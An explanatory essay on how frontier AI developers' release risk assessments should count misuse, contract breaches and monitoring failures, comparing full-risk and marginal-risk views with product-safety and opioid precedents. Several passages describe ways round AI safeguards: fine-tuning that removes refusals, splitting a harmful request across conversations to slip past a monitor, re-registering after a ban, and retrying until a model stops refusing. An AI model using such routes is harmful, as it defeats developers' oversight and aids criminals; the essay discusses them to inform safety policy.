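# Whether risk assessments for releasing frontier AI models should count misuse and the limits of monitoring

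## What a release risk assessment decides

A release risk assessment is how the developer of an AI model judges, before anyone outside the organisation can use the model, whether the harm that could follow is low enough to accept. The assessments that draw most attention concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that a large group of experts published in February 2026, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can pay that, and many others build on the models those few produce.

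A model with many possible uses is hard to assess. A firm that builds a system only to read X-rays usually works closely with the hospital that will use it, and together they can foresee most of what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with general-purpose models, where later uses change the product. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them, but it can also help thieves break in.

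A model is also only part of the system most people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and other software. Filters that block harmful requests are often outside the model, so a person who obtains only the model does not get them.

### Who stands between the model and a harm

Suppose a clinic's staff use an AI assistant to draft letters to patients. The developer trained the underlying model, taught it to refuse certain requests and wrote the usage policy. A software firm, known as a downstream modifier, trained the model further on medical text. A cloud host runs the model on its machines. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, and the receptionist who types the request is the end user. The patient who opens the letter had no part in developing, running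 or using the model.

Each of them generally sees and controls only the components it manages, a point that *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes about AI supply chains in general. The developer can read requests and answers if they pass through its own servers, but it does not know what the clinic does with the letter. The clinic knows the patient and the letter but does not know how the developer trained the model. The cloud host can cut a customer off, though it may know little about what the customer's letters are for. The software firm knows its own training data, but if it works through the developer's online interface (an API, which lets one program call another), it cannot inspect the model it is changing.

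Real chains are longer and more complicated. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list seven kinds of actor, including data suppliers and the platforms that distribute finished applications. They note that one company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, makes the GPT models and also runs a store for applications built on them. Downstream modifiers are the hardest group to keep track of. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

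Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, typically cost less than one per cent of the original training in the research that Williams and colleagues review. It can raise risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, the measures that make misuse harder. Researchers found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer cannot foresee every such change, and someone who modifies a model without knowing much about the original may not notice that its safeguards have weakened.

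### The steps of an assessment

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe five stages, which they take from general safety standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The stages overlap and repeat. One of their own examples, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, shows how they fit together. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

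During planning, the developer decides what the assessment will cover and how much risk to accept. It does this before seeing any results so that they don't influence the standard. It then identifies risks, often through threat modelling, in which staff work out who might want to cause a harm, what they would need and where the model could help. In this case, they would record criminal groups with moderate resources as the threat and small firms as the target.

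The next step is to test what the model can do. Benchmarks score its answers to fixed tasks, while red teams, people who act as attackers, look for weaknesses that fixed tests would miss. When a test shows that the model can do something harmful, the developer still has to work out how likely anyone is to use that ability and how much damage would result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testers with little time or restricted access often miss flaws, so a red team's failure to find any doesn't show that the risk is low.

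The developer next models how the capability could lead to harm. In the ransomware case, attackers use the model to collect email addresses, write the malicious program and compose convincing messages. Each step now takes less skill and less time, so more groups try and more of them succeed. This kind of help is called uplift, which means how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task compared with what that person could do without it. The developer then estimates likelihood (how many more attacks succeed in a year) and severity (how much harm each one does). These estimates are rough. There may be no past cases of rare and very severe harms to count, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that a single score can hide how uncertain an estimate is.

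Then the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, limit who has access, watch for signs of abuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Safety engineers call the risk before these measures inherent risk and the risk that remains afterwards residual risk. The developer compares the residual risk with its acceptance criterion.

In older industries that criterion is often a number. For US aircraft, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Operators must reduce risks between those levels as far as reasonably practicable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels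 of model performance that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds serve as a proxy for risk but do not measure it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, provides an illustration in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer. One of its thresholds is the ability to succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing a model that can do this, the developer must check the identity of any customer who wants its advanced hacking functions. The policy also requires a safety margin, an allowance for error between the estimated risk and the level judged unacceptable. METR does not claim that these measures would be sufficient.

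If the residual risk is acceptable, the developer releases the model. If it is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again, and if that fails, it restricts the release or withholds the model. Some developers set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The judgement remains largely the developer's own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

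A residual-risk estimate therefore rests partly on assumptions about people. Suppose the developer in the ransomware example assumes that customers will honour their contracts and that monitoring will catch criminals early. For the same model and safeguards, its estimate will be much lower than if it assumes that some customers will break their contracts and some criminals will go undetected.

### Three forms of release

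How much the developer can do about those people depends on how it releases the model. It can supply the model only to vetted customers, offer it to the public as a hosted service that runs on its own or a partner's machines, or publish the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

| | Vetted customers | Public hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
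| Who can use the model | Organisations or people the developer has checked | Anyone who can get an account and accepts the terms | Anyone who can download the weights and has the computers to run them |
| What the developer can see | Who the customer is, and use that passes through its service | Account details, and use that passes through its service | Almost nothing after the download |
| What the developer can do later | End a customer's access, tighten filters, withdraw the model | Close accounts, tighten filters, withdraw the model | Publish a safer version, while the old copies stay in circulation |

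A developer that vets users can turn someone away before any harm occurs. One that runs a public service relies more on detecting misuse as it happens. Neither is possible once the weights are public, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. The only safeguards that remain are those inside the model, chiefly its training to refuse, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo that. Running and adapting the largest models still takes money and expertise, which keeps some people out, but one well-equipped group can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for others to use.

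For this reason, Tse and colleagues propose that developers judge an open release by what a well-resourced outsider could turn the model into, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They recommend a full open release only if the risk stays broadly acceptable for altered versions too. They suggest releasing in stages or to limited groups if the risks are tolerable only with further measures, and suspending the release if the model crosses a red line.

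Hosted and open models differ in degree in some respects. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can weaken its safeguards, and even a developer that monitors its own servers sees little of how the model is used downstream. A developer can also host a model first and release its weights later. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework and so is describing its own practice. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

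### What is in dispute

The disagreement over release assessments concerns three kinds of event that people tend to discuss together.

Deliberate misuse is use by someone who means to cause harm, such as an extortion gang that has a model write its ransomware. A user can also breach the conditions of use without meaning to cause harm. A security company might sign a contract that limits a model to its own vetted staff, then share the login with a subcontractor to meet a deadline. The subcontractor may do nothing harmful with the model, but the developer's vetting no longer covers everyone who uses it.

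Some misuse also gets past monitoring or enforcement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a person who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires need to touch to start it. Each question could come from someone repairing a car, so a monitor that looks at one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag either. Enforcement can fail later too, for instance when a banned user returns under another name.

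All of these can apply to the same user. The extortion gang intends harm, breaks the usage policy and may escape notice. They are still worth separating because each depends on a different party: the user's intentions, the customer's reliability, and how well the developer's own monitoring and enforcement work. Someone could coherently think that a developer must answer for gaps in its own monitoring but not for a customer's broken promise.

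People also often confuse whether these risks belong in the assessment with how much weight they should get. The weight depends on how likely and how severe the risks are, what the developer compares them with and how large a margin it keeps. One assessor could list the car-wiring case but give it almost no weight, because a repair manual contains the same information. Another could leave it off the list. Both might approve the release, but only the first would have produced an estimate that someone else can challenge.

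Ziosi and colleagues hold that a risk assessment must cover unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that nobody intended but that could be expected from ordinary knowledge of how people behave. They treat this principle as accepted and the difficulty as putting it into practice, and they report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Not everyone would agree that the principle is settled or that it resolves much.

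There are broadly three views on how a developer should count harm from misuse, broken conditions and failed monitoring. The first is that the developer should estimate all of this harm and include it in the residual risk. The second is that the developer should count only the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The third is that users and deployers who misuse a model or break its conditions should answer for the harm, and the developer's release decision should not depend on what they might do. Supporters of the second view can accept that misuse belongs in the assessment and object only to the weight it gets, while supporters of the third would leave much of it out.

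## The case for counting misuse and failed monitoring in full

A developer that tests a model in its own offices chooses who uses it and can read everything they type. After a public release, the users include people who want to commit fraud, people who never read the usage policy and people who try to get round the filters for fun. Supporters of counting misuse in full argue that the developer has to estimate the harm all of them will do, because that harm will follow from its decision to release the model.

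An assessor who leaves out some of the people who might misuse a model is in effect estimating their number at zero. A developer does this when it assumes that every vetted customer will honour their contract, though probably nobody at the company believes that. If its staff guessed instead that two customers in a hundred would share their logins, the guess might be wrong, but it would probably be closer to the truth.

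The size of a risk also doesn't depend on who is to blame for the harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues give it priority over ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A company focused on its own objectives can deal with a risk by passing it to someone else, for example through a contract that makes the customer liable for misuse. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such transfers from their account of mitigation because a transfer does not itself reduce harm. If a criminal uses a clinic's account to defraud patients, the patients are harmed regardless of which company has to pay the legal bills under the contract.

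### How much credit a safeguard earns

On this view, a developer may leave misuse out of its risk estimate only if tests show that its safeguards stop that misuse. If a filter blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests in a realistic test, the estimate still includes the other 10, along with anything a more skilled attacker could get past the filter.

A good test result may not carry over to a customer's product. In 2024, CDT and Data & Society, two US non-profits concerned with civil liberties and the social effects of technology, commented on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They warned that deployers often adapt a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) in ways that bypass the developer's safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. They wanted developers to teach red teams the common ways of bypassing safeguards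 and to let them work in realistic deployment settings.

How much credit a developer can take for monitoring depends on how quickly it stops misuse. If a monitor spots an extortion gang after a week and the developer closes the account, the developer can count only the attacks this prevented after that, not those the gang had already launched. If the gang had a working program by the second day, closing the account may have prevented very little.

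The developer is often the party best placed to prevent the harm. It can retrain a model or add a filter once and protect every customer of its hosted service. Otherwise, thousands of firms that build on the model would each have to do that work, and the victims may not know that anyone is using AI against them. Sometimes a customer is better placed. A clinic, for example, is more likely than the developer to notice that a letter asks a patient for bank details, but the developer can still estimate how often clinics will miss such letters.

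Mistakes are also harder to accept when nobody can reverse them. A developer that underestimates how much spam its model will produce can tighten the filters the following week, but it can't recall a pathogen that someone has released. For irreversible harms, supporters want a safety margin, such as those in METR's sample policy and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Who supports it

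No organisation has set out this whole position, but researchers, evaluators and lawmakers have each defended large parts of it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that "decision-makers must look beyond intended uses". The evaluator METR combines a safety margin with identity checks in its sample policy.

CDT and Data & Society told the institute, "A foundation model's susceptibility to misuse does not just depend on its capabilities." An assessor also has to consider which malicious people can get access, what they want, what equipment and knowledge they already have, and how well society can defend itself. The two groups also criticised the draft for leaving out bias and discrimination, since a malicious user could deliberately exploit a model's biases to deny some people a fair share of resources.

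Some survey evidence suggests wider support. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 safety measures. One was a risk assessment before deployment that would cover reasonably foreseeable misuse and inform the decision to deploy. Between 70 and 86 per cent of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that it would be effective. But they had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Only 7.9 per cent of the sample, about six people, worked in industry. The experts also judged whether assessments would reduce risk, not how a developer should count the misuse it expects to miss.

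Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the US Congress on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer wants officials "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", and argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this. President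 Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access and rules out mandatory licensing.

British members of parliament have moved in a similar direction. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in regulation that include safety evidence before release, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible.

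### A government hazard scale

A more far-reaching American proposal, also from November 2026, is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). It is unsigned, so its support in government or industry is unclear. The proposal objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and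 test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

The idea of counting misuse and failed monitoring in full comes from nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. The Department of Energy categorizes a nuclear facility by what could happen if its radioactive material escaped and nothing contained it. A Category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond its own site, while a Category 3 facility could cause significant harm only close to the source. An operator's good record does not lower the category. If regulators treated AI the same way, they would set a model's level by what it could do in the wrong hands, and the developer would get no credit at that stage for its usage policy or monitoring.

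This approach avoids having to guess how many criminals will use a model before deciding how closely to guard it. But it is harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can measure the radioactive material in a building, whereas Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding systems. A model given better tools could therefore belong at a higher level six months after release. The author also leaves the hardest decisions to the agencies, including where each level begins and how much misuse may remain once safeguards are in place. Because the examiners would deal only with national security, the scheme would mostly exclude ordinary fraud and harassment.

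### Foreseeable misuse in product safety

Engineers had accepted part of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note to the definition extends this to all types of users, including children and elderly people. A designer has to identify both the intended use and this kind of misuse, estimate the risk from both and reduce it if it is too high.

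The guide also sets an order for reducing the risk. The designer first tries to make the product itself safer, then adds guards or other protective devices, and only then relies on warnings and instructions. Warnings come last because they work only if people read and follow them. For an AI model, removing dangerous knowledge during training would be a design change, a filter would be a guard, and the usage policy would be an instruction. A developer that relied mainly on its usage policy would depend on the type of measure product engineers trust least.

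The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted both misuse and failed parental supervision when it regulated cigarette lighters. Manufacturers do not intend small children to use lighters, and parents know to keep them out of reach, but the commission decided that children would get hold of them anyway. Since 1994 it has required disposable lighters to defeat at least 85 per cent of the young children who try to operate them in a test. The commission measured the safeguard and accepted that some children would still succeed.

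Product safety gives good support for counting the security company in the previous section that shares its login to meet a deadline, but weaker support for counting deliberate crime like the extortion gang's. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, but a typical case would be a nurse who silences an alarm because it keeps going off. Kitchen-knife makers do not normally estimate how many stabbings will follow from a new design. The regulation of opioid painkillers is a closer precedent for counting the gang.

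### How the FDA counted opioid abuse

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for sale if its benefits outweigh its risks. For most drugs, the agency looks mainly at what happens to patients who take them as directed. With opioids, it has also counted the harm to people who abuse them, including people who never had a prescription.

In 2006 the FDA approved Opana ER, a tablet made by Endo Pharmaceuticals that released the opioid oxymorphone slowly to treat lasting pain. People who abused the drug crushed the tablets and snorted the powder to get the whole dose at once. In 2012 Endo replaced the tablets with a version meant to be harder to crush, snort or inject, and asked the FDA to let it describe these properties on the label. The FDA allowed the new tablets onto the market but rejected the proposed wording, because Endo's data did not show that the change would meaningfully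 reduce abuse.

Other companies did earn that credit, including Purdue Pharma, which the FDA allowed in 2013 to describe its redesigned OxyContin as abuse-deterrent. The agency's guidance for such claims, completed in 2015, describes four kinds of evidence. First, laboratory staff try to crush and dissolve the tablets. Second, researchers measure how quickly the drug enters the blood after tampering. Third, they ask experienced drug users how much they like the result. Fourth, the company studies whether abuse falls once the product is on sale. The first three resemble a red team's work before an AI release, while the fourth depends on monitoring afterwards.

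After Endo redesigned Opana ER, people who abused it shifted from snorting to injecting it, and some shared needles. An HIV outbreak followed in Scott County, Indiana. By November 2015, health officials had diagnosed HIV in 181 people, about 88 per cent of whom said they had injected extended-release oxymorphone. In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the redesigned drug no longer outweighed its risks. On 8 June the agency asked Endo to take it off the market, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid painkiller because of the public health consequences of abuse.

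Endo replied that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks when suitable patients used it as intended. That may well have been true, but the FDA was asking about the effects of selling the drug to a population in which some people would inject it. The following month, Endo agreed to stop selling it.

In 2018 the FDA approved Dsuvia, a very strong opioid tablet, despite the risk that people would abuse it, but only for use in certified, medically supervised settings such as hospitals. In draft guidance the next year, the agency said it would consider the wider public health effects of new opioids, including the risks to people other than the patient. Offering a powerful model only to vetted customers is similar to restricting Dsuvia to certified settings.

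The biggest problem with using opioids as a model for AI is timing. The FDA doubted that Endo's new Opana ER tablets would reduce abuse, but it still let the company sell them. It withdrew its support after five years of sales, when it had records of who had abused the drug and how. An AI developer has to make its first release decision without such records. The case is therefore better evidence for acting on misuse once it appears than for the claim that anyone can predict it.

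The benefits of a frontier model are also harder to compare than those of Opana ER. Opana ER treated one kind of problem, and doctors could prescribe other painkillers, whereas a frontier model may help with thousands of unrelated tasks, many of which nobody has listed. The harm is harder to trace too. People in Indiana could name the drug they had injected, but a firm hit by ransomware may never learn which model helped to write it. A mistake before the release of an open-weight model is also more serious than it was for the FDA, because copies of the model do not run out as the tablets eventually did after Endo stopped supplying them.

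### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can forecast misuse accurately enough for the forecast to be useful. Ziosi and colleagues, who want developers to look for misuse, concede that methods for anticipating it "remain immature". An estimate that two per cent of customers will break their contracts can look like a measurement even if it began as a guess. Supporters answer that a developer has to guess anyway, because it must decide whether to release the model. It can give a range, state its assumptions and correct them after starting with a small group of users. It can also measure some of the inputs, such as how long testers need to find a bypass.

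This reply is convincing for fraud and common cybercrime, where police and insurers have plenty of past cases, but less so for a biological attack that has never happened. Estimates for such an attack might range from almost no risk to thousands of deaths, and a margin wide enough to cover the highest estimate could rule out any release.

A developer can count a harm and still accept it, so counting misuse in full would not rule out every general-purpose tool. People use cars, chemistry textbooks and search engines to commit crimes, and no safeguard stops all of them. After the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 over one successful bypass in 2026, critics could fear that developers might never release anything useful if a single bypass were enough to condemn a model. But existing safety rules tolerate some known risks. The child-resistance standard for cigarette lighters lets up to 15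 per cent of the children in the test operate them, and the FDA continues to approve opioids that it knows some people will abuse.

Supporters of a full count have not said at what level of risk a developer should stop. Two developers could agree on every number in an estimate and still disagree about whether to release the model. CDT and Data & Society asked the US government in 2024 for clearer guidance on how developers should set their tolerance for risk, and for more openness about how they calculate it. More than two years later, the first gap on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list is still the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

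A third group of critics accepts the estimate but says that it leaves out what people lose when developers delay or restrict a model. If a developer holds back a model that could have helped hospitals repair their software, patients go without that benefit for as long as the delay lasts, which could be a year. Safeguards also burden people who have done nothing wrong. CDT and Data & Society cite research in which automated filters for training data disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ+ people. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses could similarly hinder a vaccine researcher.

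Supporters can reply that their view allows a developer to count benefits, as the FDA did, provided the developer is as strict about them as about the harms and includes only those it has reason to expect in actual use. This would be a fair answer if all the proposals worked that way, but some have no step for weighing benefits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* begins by acknowledging that the same models could help to cure deadly diseases and to build biological weapons, then ties the required safeguards to the danger alone. Under this framework, two equally dangerous models would need the same protection even if only one of them could help to find a cure.

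## The case for counting only the risk a release adds

Suppose a developer expects extortion gangs to use its new model in 100 successful ransomware attacks a year. If the gangs would have carried out 90 of those attacks anyway, with the help of existing models, search engines or human experts, the release adds only ten. People who want developers to count only this marginal risk agree that misuse belongs in a release assessment, but they would put ten attacks in the estimate, not 100.

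Supporters of a full count also make a comparison when they estimate uplift, the extra help a model gives. The two sides disagree about the baseline, the situation an assessor compares the release with. A release can look dangerous if the assessor assumes that a gang would otherwise have no AI, but harmless if the gang would otherwise have a rival developer's model from last month.

### The 2024 framework

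The idea entered AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. In 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on their risks and benefits, and some researchers were warning that criminals and terrorists would use them to write scams or make biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that most of these warnings didn't compare the models with what was already available. A model might give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but so might Wikipedia. Most of the 25 authors were academics and civil-society researchers, though some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

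They proposed six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse. One of their examples was sexual images of real people, made without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. In this case, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
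3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm. People with little technical skill can use a fine-tuned open model to produce images of a particular person, and there had already been several real incidents.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading, but websites can remove versions tailored to this purpose.
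6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here, but little when used to search software for security flaws. Attackers had already used automated tools to find flaws for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this purpose.

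That second conclusion, from February 2024, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The 2024 finding therefore needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to a current model.

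Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these six studies might still be right, but had not shown that open models added to the risk. An incomplete study doesn't show that the added risk is small, either. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that their framework could not settle a release decision by itself, because it cannot weigh benefits against risks or cover threats that nobody has thought of.

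### The NTIA report and later uses

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report counted a risk as marginal only if open models posed more of it than both closed models and other technologies such as search engines, and future open models posed more of it than those already in circulation.

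Many of the organisations that commented to NTIA supported this kind of comparison. They included Meta and Microsoft, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and CDT, which in the same year criticised the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on misuse. An organisation can consistently ask developers to look harder for misuse and to compare it with a baseline.

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and it left open the possibility of later restrictions. But it warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also said that researchers mostly study released models, so proof that a developer should have withheld one may arrive too late.

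NTIA was deciding whether the government should treat open models differently from closed ones. Developers have since applied the idea of counting only added risk to their own releases, including closed models. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of these referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Some let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The EU's code of practice has a related rule for "similarly safe" models. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic compared it with other models.

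Developers do not agree on what baseline to use when measuring added risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that some compare a new model with human performance, and others with an earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Tse and colleagues use a comparison with the best closed models to decide how closely to examine an open release. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

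### What withholding a model achieves

If an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards is already free to download, a gang that cannot get the new model will use that one and attack just as many firms. The developer then prevents no attacks by withholding its model, and denies it to everyone who would have used it well.

Some of those people defend against attacks. A hospital's security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines and search its software for flaws without sending patient data to an outside company. Some research into how models work needs the weights, which a hosted service doesn't provide. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without the usual filters. Open models also help people whose languages the large developers neglect.

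Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, according to Williams and colleagues, who consider it a generally sensible measure although they criticise comparisons with rivals. Researchers can give one group of volunteers a new model and another group only existing tools, then compare how well they do, but no such experiment can show how many attacks there will be worldwide.

A comparison can also show where protection would do the most good. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. This result may not hold for today's models, which are much more capable. But if information is not what stops an attacker, companies that make DNA to order could prevent more harm by screening orders than a developer could by withholding a model.

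This argument depends on criminals having an equal alternative. Williams and colleagues point out that the criminals have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist who doesn't know which model is the most dangerous may try the most famous one. Moving from a hosted service to an open model can take computing power and skill. Someone who combines two models with different strengths may also achieve what they couldn't with either alone. The developer has to establish how capable the rival model is and how well its safeguards work, and rivals often keep some of that private.

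### How small increases add up

Even accurate comparisons can mislead if each developer compares its model with the one released before it. Suppose criminals would carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks a year without AI, and every developer accepts a release that raises the current number by up to 5 per cent. Five developers then release three models each, and every release raises the number by the full 5 per cent.

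| | Attacks a year | Increase over the last release | Increase over the level without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 1,000 | | |
| After 1 release | 1,050 | 5% | 5% |
| After 5 releases | 1,276 | 5% | 28% |
| After 10 releases | 1,629 | 5% | 63% |
| After 15 releases | 2,079 | 5% | 108% |

All five developers have correctly reported the increase from each of their releases, but attacks have more than doubled, and nobody has assessed whether that is acceptable.

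The numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can appear safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A post-AI baseline rises with every release. The paper also found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

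The same percentage increase adds more attacks as the total grows. In the example, the first release adds 50 attacks a year and the fifteenth adds 99, although both are increases of 5 per cent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute numbers for this reason, and notes that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also notes that if developers included the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each company might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

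### Unsafe baselines and cheaper models

Some critics object to comparing even a single release with existing models, because those models may already be too dangerous. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a laboratory whose virus experiments are so poorly secured that they have a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not make that risk acceptable.

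A careless developer adds less marginal risk when its rivals are more dangerous. If two laboratories each had an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one doing so would be 96 per cent. A third, equally careless laboratory would raise that to 99.2 per cent, and could truthfully claim to have added about three percentage points.

Williams and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, since the others had failed too. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. They also suggest that an aviation regulator would not let one company lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

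Regulators sometimes use existing risk as a standard. A principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. This test is reasonable if the existing systems are already acceptably safe, as one would hope of a railway that has run for years under close regulation. That assumption is much harder to make about AI models that have been on the market for a few months.

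A comparison that looks only at capability can also go wrong. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. But on the tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task and Claude cost $12.50. These figures use advertised rates, so actual costs may differ. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

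A developer that compared only the scores might conclude that the DeepSeek model added nothing. But a criminal with a small budget could make about 45 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and would have no account that anyone could close. The same could be true of a model that scored somewhat worse. Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can reasonably answer that a proper comparison would include price, ease of use and safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues considered ease of use when they assessed sexual images. The objection therefore applies only to comparisons that leave out such factors.

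### Fixed baselines and limits on the total

Keeping the baseline fixed is one way to stop small increases from disappearing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would occur without language models, using statistics, past cases and expert review. It then estimates how much the models add. A developer that did this in the ransomware example would report the figures in the last column of the table.

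A fixed baseline shows the total risk, but someone still has to decide when it is too high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the trend across many releases calls for a different threshold. If the limit in the example were 25 per cent above the level without AI, the fifth release would push the total past it.

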